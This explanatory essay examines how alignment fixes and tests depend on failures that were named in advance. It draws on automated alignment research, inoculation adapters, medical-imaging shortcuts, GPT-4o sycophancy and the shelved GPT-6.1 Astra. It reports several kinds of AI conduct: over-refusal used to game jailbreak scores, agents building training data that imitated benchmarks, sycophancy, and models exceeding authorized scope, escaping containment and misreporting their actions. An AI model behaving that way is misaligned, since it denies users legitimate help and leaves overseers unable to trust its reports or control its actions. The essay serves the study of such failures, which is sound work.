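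A method is also disqualified if it clearly lowers the model's score on a test of general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following. This check is lenient. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

### What the agents achieved

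According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also held on almost every failure in audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model converses with the model under test and another judges the conversation.

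The researchers had chosen the methods for these last two checks based on their scores on the hidden benchmark. They point out that the hidden benchmark therefore served as validation data for that choice, and that the Petri audit was the test.

They also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods. These people submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

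The human researchers had one attempt and saw no results, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150, so luck alone would have raised it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and humans closed 20%, but these figures are not directly comparable either. The 20% is the average of six human proposals, whereas the 85% averages the results of whole searches. According to the same summary, the best automated method was only 20% better than the best human one. Like the agents, the humans received the list of benchmarks.

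### Optimizing for a single benchmark

A smaller experiment in the study is more relevant to failures nobody named. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark to optimize. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

The researchers repeated this with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When the researchers tested each team's winner on three held-out benchmarks, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

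The jailbreak agents also found that refusing more requests of every kind was an easy proxy for refusing harmful ones. On the HarmBench benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed it. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers had expected agents to try this, so they had a check that caught it. A proxy that raised the score as much, but that nobody had thought to check for, would have gone to the top of the leaderboard.

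If a fix for one prompt-injection benchmark does nothing for another, there is little reason to expect it to help with a different kind of failure. Using several benchmarks did produce methods that also worked on the hidden one. Training against several failures might similarly help with a failure left off the list, but the experiment did not test this.

### What the hidden benchmark tests

Chen and colleagues require a hidden benchmark to come from a different domain or use fresh scenarios, and to probe the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents optimized. They kept the mechanism the same because they wanted to know whether a fix worked on new material. In their example, a model may lie because it is under pressure or because someone has instructed it to, and a fix for one need not work for the other.

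| Failure | Hidden benchmark | What is new to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | More text-adventure games from a collection the agents had optimized on | The games |
| Hallucination | Checking whether summaries are consistent with their sources | The dataset and its domain |
| Prompt injection | Attacks on a model that uses software tools | The setting and the format |

Success here is good evidence that a method has done more than fit its benchmarks, but it supports generalization only within a failure named in advance. Similarly, testing the mouse in new mazes could not show that the mouse wants the dish if the cheese and the dish still moved together.

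The study already has most of what a stronger test would need. Each main search used benchmarks for only one failure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a method could have caused a different failure without affecting its score. They could instead train against nine failures and measure the tenth, giving the agents no benchmarks for it. An improvement on the tenth would be evidence that a method helps with failures it did not target. Repeating this with each failure left out in turn would be better still, because some failures, such as deception and concealing uncertainty, may be closely related.

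### Ten failures at once

The study does include a check on whether fixing one failure makes another worse. Twelve agents spent a week improving a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. This time Petri scored ten kinds of harm together, including some that were not on the earlier list, such as encouraging self-harm. If I is the set of dimensions that a method improves, and $c_i$ is the fraction of the gap it closes on dimension i, its score is

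$$\frac{|I|}{10}\left(\prod_{i \in I} c_i\right)^{1/|I|}.$$

A method that closes 0.3 of the gap on eight dimensions and none of it on the other two scores 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. The researchers also rejected any method that made any of the ten dimensions significantly worse.

On the smaller model, 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten dimensions, as did 141 of 227 on the larger one. Small losses were common, but the rule against significant ones took effect only twice. The serious trade-off was with helpfulness. The highest-scoring submission on the smaller model reached 48.02 out of 100 but refused too many harmless requests, and the best one that passed every check scored only 21.61.

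This is reassuring about those ten dimensions, but less so about a repair that targets only one, because the agents earned a higher score for improving all ten. Similarly, in UrbanCars, one method handled both shortcuts well only when it had labels for both.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best solution scored 65% on an audit of ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic describes this solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but production training presumably had to deal with many other problems. The researchers caution that the result does not directly apply to alignment overall, because they treated and measured only the ten failures.

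### Reliable mitigation, or mitigation of well-characterized failures

Anthropic's research blog titles the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes the evidence much better, because every failure in the study had a definition and a way of measuring it before the agents began.

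The two versions also differ in how they explain why this research is comparatively safe to automate. Both respond to the concern in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that automated research could look convincing but contain serious undetected errors, leaving people wrongly confident that a system is aligned. The blog version says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper refers more cautiously to benchmarks and evaluations specified beforehand. The paper's wording is better because fallible humans chose the benchmarks, and if they left out an important failure, the scores would not reveal the omission.

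Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to evaluate, and that benchmarks and audits are only stand-ins for misbehaviour in real use. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning, and their methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In most, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in ten it had built training data that imitated a benchmark. None of these became a reported method.

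They list unknown and rare failures among the problems still to solve, because the agents have nothing to optimize without a benchmark. Their suggestions include training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier generations, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full evaluation.

### Test cases grown from one example

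A system released in March 2026 already does something like the last of these. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of unsafe behaviour and forms hypotheses about which other requests might cause it. Each new hypothesis changes an earlier one in at most two ways, such as the topic or structure of the request. For each hypothesis, the agent generates 20 harmful requests and 20 harmless counterparts. It trains the model on some of the hypotheses and reserves others, chosen to be significantly different, for testing.

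Chen and colleagues used benchmarks other researchers had built, whereas A3 writes its own test cases, so it can explore variations its users would not have thought of. But all of these variations are based on one example of a failure that somebody has already found. The same agent also writes the training cases, so if it overlooks a way of provoking the failure, that way will probably be missing from both sets.

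Zhang and colleagues partly address this with outside benchmarks. A small Qwen model's sycophancy rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0% on one of them, and its score on a test of political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. These are solid results on material the agent had not written, but they still concern the failures it had set out to fix.

### Inoculation against a trait

A different approach, inoculation prompting, elicits the unwanted trait on purpose during training so that the model does not acquire it generally. Researchers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leave it out afterwards. The instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour in the data, so training puts less pressure on the model to behave that way without it.

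Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of additional weights that can be attached to a model and removed again:

1. Train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it, keep its weights fixed, and train a second adapter on the real data, which shows a wanted and an unwanted trait together.
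3. Discard the inoculation adapter and use the model with only the second one.

One experiment trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French. The model was meant to learn to answer in French but not to develop emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful answer leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The set-up resembles CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end, because the training examples show both traits and only one should carry over to new situations.

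Across nine pairs of traits, the basic adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but preserved less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting did. Two variants, which learn how strongly to apply the adapter, preserved more of the wanted trait but suppressed less of the unwanted one. Riché and colleagues caution that the confidence intervals are wide, so the size of any advantage over earlier methods is uncertain.

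Designers have to know the unwanted trait well enough to collect examples that show it in isolation. The examples don't need to match the real training data, since adapters trained on unrelated conversations worked about as well. The model also doesn't have to be able to show the trait on request, which inoculation prompting requires. In one test, the data taught a model to write French in a cipher that it could not produce when asked. With the adapter, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher.

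Riché and colleagues ran a control experiment that shows roughly what happens when designers inoculate against the wrong trait. They replaced the correct adapter with one trained on an unrelated trait, such as writing in capital letters when the real problem was harmful financial advice. In several set-ups this worked better than ordinary training, but overall it suppressed the unwanted trait significantly less than the correct adapter did. It also weakened the wanted trait. They suggest the model may have learned to show both traits only while the adapter was attached. If so, even the partial benefit had little to do with distinguishing a good trait from a bad one. An adapter with random weights had no benefit.

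Inoculation can also have side effects. After inoculation prompting, instructions that resembled the one used in training could bring the unwanted trait back, even if they told the model not to behave that way. Riché and colleagues call these "surprising backdoors". They found no new ones with the basic adapter in their three main tests, but found some with the variants. After any of these methods, the model could still show the unwanted trait when directly asked for it. One variant also made the model's answers less coherent in three of the nine set-ups.

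The researchers measured the two traits they had chosen, the narrow harmful behaviour in the training data, and coherence. They did not look for a third trait the model might have picked up. Emergent misalignment is a broad target, because any coherent and sufficiently harmful answer to their 48 test questions counted, including kinds of harm nobody had listed. But if the extreme-sports data had also taught the model to recommend expensive equipment, the measurements probably would not have shown it.

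### Audits with criteria written in advance

In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, even the open-ended audits depended on named failures. The auditor invented its own scenarios, which might have reduced this dependence, but each Petri audit began with instructions that named the mechanism and asked for scenarios that would elicit the behaviour the benchmarks measured. The judge had a separate scale for each failure. On the jailbreak scale, a clear refusal without harmful content received the best mark, so a reply that refused the request but flattered the user excessively would have scored perfectly on that scale.

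Riché and colleagues used Petri to search for backdoors that their own prompts had missed. They described the unwanted trait and the subject of the training data to Petri's auditor, and told it not to ask for either directly. The auditor held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several models. The researchers then took the prompts that had drawn the most worrying answers and tried them on every model. These prompts did not significantly increase harmful answers from models trained with the basic adapter, which the researchers call weak evidence that the backdoors were absent or much reduced.

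Audits of this kind are useful because designers don't have to know which situations will expose a failure, though they still have to know what the failure is. The equivalent in a maze would be to ask an auditor to find out whether the mouse is following position, and let the auditor build the levels.

The audits also showed differences that the benchmarks had missed. In one search for sycophancy fixes, Chen and colleagues let the agents try only ideas that a judge rated as novel. The winning method beat the one from the ordinary search on the benchmarks but did worse in the Petri audit, where it was barely better than the original model. On deception, where lower audit scores are safer, the original model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top therefore made no measurable difference to the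 audit score. The researchers offer several possible explanations, including that there is a limit to how much generalization the benchmarks can induce.

Any audit needs some criterion of success, but the criterion can be broader than a scale for one failure. When Petri scored ten dimensions together, a conversation designed to provoke one kind of harm could also reveal another. A judge could go further and compare each conversation with a general description of how the designers want the model to behave. That might catch a failure nobody had listed if the description was good enough and some scenario happened to provoke the failure, but neither condition is guaranteed. In AuditBench, where the investigator did not know the planted behaviour, Petri's reports did not raise the investigator's success rate.

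Researchers can at least keep the transcripts and have a judge score them for any failure someone identifies later. That is impossible with a benchmark that recorded only right and wrong answers. But the transcripts will help only if the auditor's scenarios gave the model a chance to fail in that way.

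## Unwanted goals discovered in real use

Until somebody notices an unanticipated proxy, it has no benchmark. Researchers have found some unwanted goals by accident and others by testing systems in new settings. Companies have found further failures after release, though a failure can surprise developers even if they had thought of it before.

### How researchers found the first examples

Most published examples of goal misgeneralization began with a proxy that someone had already thought of. A reader, Maximilian Kaufmann, asked how much "coaxing" the examples in the DeepMind paper had needed. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's lead authors, replied under the forum post *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, writing from memory and expecting some details to be wrong.

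| Example | Proxy | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| Monster Gridworld | Collect shields as well as apples | The team chose the mechanism first and adjusted the game until it appeared |
| Tree Gridworld | Chop trees as fast as possible | The team simplified a game that had not worked |
| Evaluating Expressions | Ask a question before answering | The team predicted it, and the first attempt worked |
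| Coloured spheres | Follow the partner | Found without coaxing |
| InstructGPT | Give informative answers, even harmful ones | Found without coaxing, but may not be goal misgeneralization |

In Monster Gridworld, early agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, which spoiled the demonstration, so the team made the monsters faster. Tree Gridworld was supposed to be a never-ending version of the same game, but the agent typically didn't learn to collect shields. The team then kept only the trees, which grow back more slowly when few remain. The agent became good at chopping them down and cleared most of its worlds of trees completely.

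The Evaluating Expressions example started from a guess that a system might come to value gathering information for its own sake. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues about expressions with exactly two unknown variables. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was.

Other guesses failed. For example, the team thought a model that summarized news might learn to state facts about the world, and so invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The model sometimes did invent facts, but the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it was competently pursuing a goal.

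This process favours proxies that a person can think of in advance, as does planting flaws for a blind test. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their designed examples provide little evidence of how common the failure is. They suggest varying the features that stay fixed in training and measuring what fraction of them cause goal misgeneralization. This would require a list of features, but nobody would have to suspect any particular one.

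The agent that visits coloured spheres is better evidence that such failures arise without anyone setting them up. Another team had built it to learn from expert partners, and Shah et al. heard about its behaviour from a colleague. Pairing the agent with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order was enough to expose the proxy, because the original reward still gave the right score. But someone had to think of trying a bad partner, which is close to suspecting that the agent follows partners blindly.

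InstructGPT is harder to classify. OpenAI had trained this language model on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The answer was clearly harmful, but OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent. The forum post proposes asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, in which case the model misgeneralized its goal. Otherwise, the reward was at fault.

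### Pneumonia at another hospital

Medical imaging shows that a test can expose a proxy its designers don't already know. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York, then tested the networks on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

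The measure of performance was the AUC, the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network trained on both hospitals' data scored 0.931 on X-rays from those hospitals that it hadn't been trained on, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2%) than in the NIH data (1.2%), so a network could score well by recognizing the hospital. About 91.5% of all the X-rays labelled as pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 79.9% of the others came from the NIH. If a rule simply ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and ties count as half, its AUC is

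$$\frac{0.915 + 0.799}{2} \approx 0.857.$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on the test images, although it ignores everything in the X-ray that might show disease.

The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so its lower score in Indiana doesn't mean that it was worse at reading X-rays there. The test in Indiana showed that 0.931 greatly overstated how well the network recognized pneumonia. Scoring the X-rays from the two original hospitals separately would have shown this too, but someone would have had to think of separating them.

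The researchers could run the test in Indiana using X-rays with diagnoses, without having to know what the network was using instead of signs of disease. They had already compared performance across hospitals when they planned to test whether a network could recognize where an X-ray came from. It correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most parts of the image were enough on their own.

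They then checked that differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals could produce the problem. Each new training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at those hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
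| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored in internal tests, while its score in Indiana was lower than with balanced data. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the internal and Indiana scores was statistically significant in every unbalanced case.

Testing at one hospital might not have avoided the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

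### Hip fractures and matched patients

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), the researchers looked for shortcuts without going to another hospital. Their network detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike in other ways:

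| How the researchers chose patients without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in how the hospital had handled the X-ray | 0.52 |

The last group of variables included the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Once these were matched too, the network did no better than chance. It had apparently been predicting fractures mostly from the kind of patient and the hospital's procedures.

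Unlike the test in Indiana, this one needed a list of possible shortcuts, but the list could be long and nobody had to know which items mattered. The test could not rule out a shortcut that the hospital had not recorded. Badgeley and colleagues also reanalysed a better fracture detector from another team, which scored 0.99 both before and after matching. That is good evidence that the detector did not depend on the matched variables, though this reanalysis matched fewer of them.

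Researchers have continued to test across sites and equipment. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, studied COVID-19 X-rays from two centres and several models of X-ray device. Even new data from the same institution can reveal a problem. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 on one set of patients to 0.67 on a second set, part of which was collected later. A drop like this is a warning, but it does not show that the classifier relied on a shortcut, because the second set could also contain harder cases.

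Testing a classifier at different hospitals would not reveal a shortcut that exists at all of them. Zech and colleagues suggest this could happen with classifiers that detect chest drains instead of a collapsed lung. Testing such a classifier on untreated patients would expose the problem, but someone would have to think of separating them from the rest.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

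OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's instructions in response, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several kinds of checks that the update had passed. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations focused mainly on harm by malicious users but also covered sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. Experts talked to the model at length, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

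The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the positive results over the experts' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

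No evaluation in the release process specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. A sycophancy benchmark might well have caught the problem, and OpenAI could have built one without any new insight into how the model could fail.

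After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative, and to give more weight to expert testing. It planned an optional early testing phase for some releases.

The cause is less clear. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, the company gave a more detailed but tentative account, in which several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have made the model more sycophantic. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's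 memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

OpenAI's account reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. It is also unclear whether the combined reward scored flattery above honesty. If it did, the problem was a badly specified reward, not goal misgeneralization.

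### GPT-6.1 Astra and a test built from an earlier failure

In September 2026, internal tests stopped OpenAI's planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved the model because it sometimes went beyond its authorized task and did not always report its actions accurately, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name the evaluations, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out.

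OpenAI already had tests for this kind of failure. After its models escaped containment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for developers, the company drew on the incident to build a test of whether a model exceeds its authorized scope when faced with a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, never did. The company has not said whether this was one of the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 did worse.

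GPT-6 Astra scored zero on this test, but the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, as reported in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The results don't contradict each other because the tests differed, but a model can improve on the failure its developers test for while getting worse on a closely related one. On 9 September, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

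The shelved model's behaviour could be a case of goal misgeneralization. "Finish the task" and "finish the task within the user's limits" lead to the same actions whenever those limits don't get in the way. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when work becomes difficult, and that OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorization. But telling whether the model had learned a proxy goal or the reward itself was faulty would require knowing how training scored a model that stopped to ask permission.

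OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, nearly two months after holding back its predecessor, GPT-6.1, to establish stronger safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives no scores for scope or honesty, so the release alone is weak evidence that OpenAI has solved those problems.

### Deciding what the right outcome was

Testing a model in a new hospital changes the scanners, the patients and the staff's habits at once. These changes can break the link between a proxy and the intended goal even if the designers never thought of that proxy. This is much harder in a maze where they choose every object. Public use is even more varied. But someone still has to recognize a bad result, which can be difficult even when the task seems to have a clear right answer.

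The pneumonia labels came from radiologists' reports, and the labeling standard differed between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, software marked an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may explain some of the variation in how common pneumonia appeared to be. They also note that an X-ray alone cannot establish the diagnosis, which depends on the patient's symptoms too. If the labels at a new hospital had relied on the same shortcut as the network, a test there would have counted the network's mistakes as correct.

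Something similar happened with GPT-4o. Its A/B test used real people in ordinary conversations, but the test largely measured whether they liked the answers, and a flattering model can do well on that measure. The expert testers had a better standard because they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, but the company gave their doubts less weight than the users' approval.

When an agent works alone for hours, even the expert's impression may not be enough. A user may be satisfied with the finished work even if the agent's report of how it did the work is false. To grade the result correctly, a tester needs to know what the user authorized and have a record of the agent's actions that doesn't depend on the agent's account.
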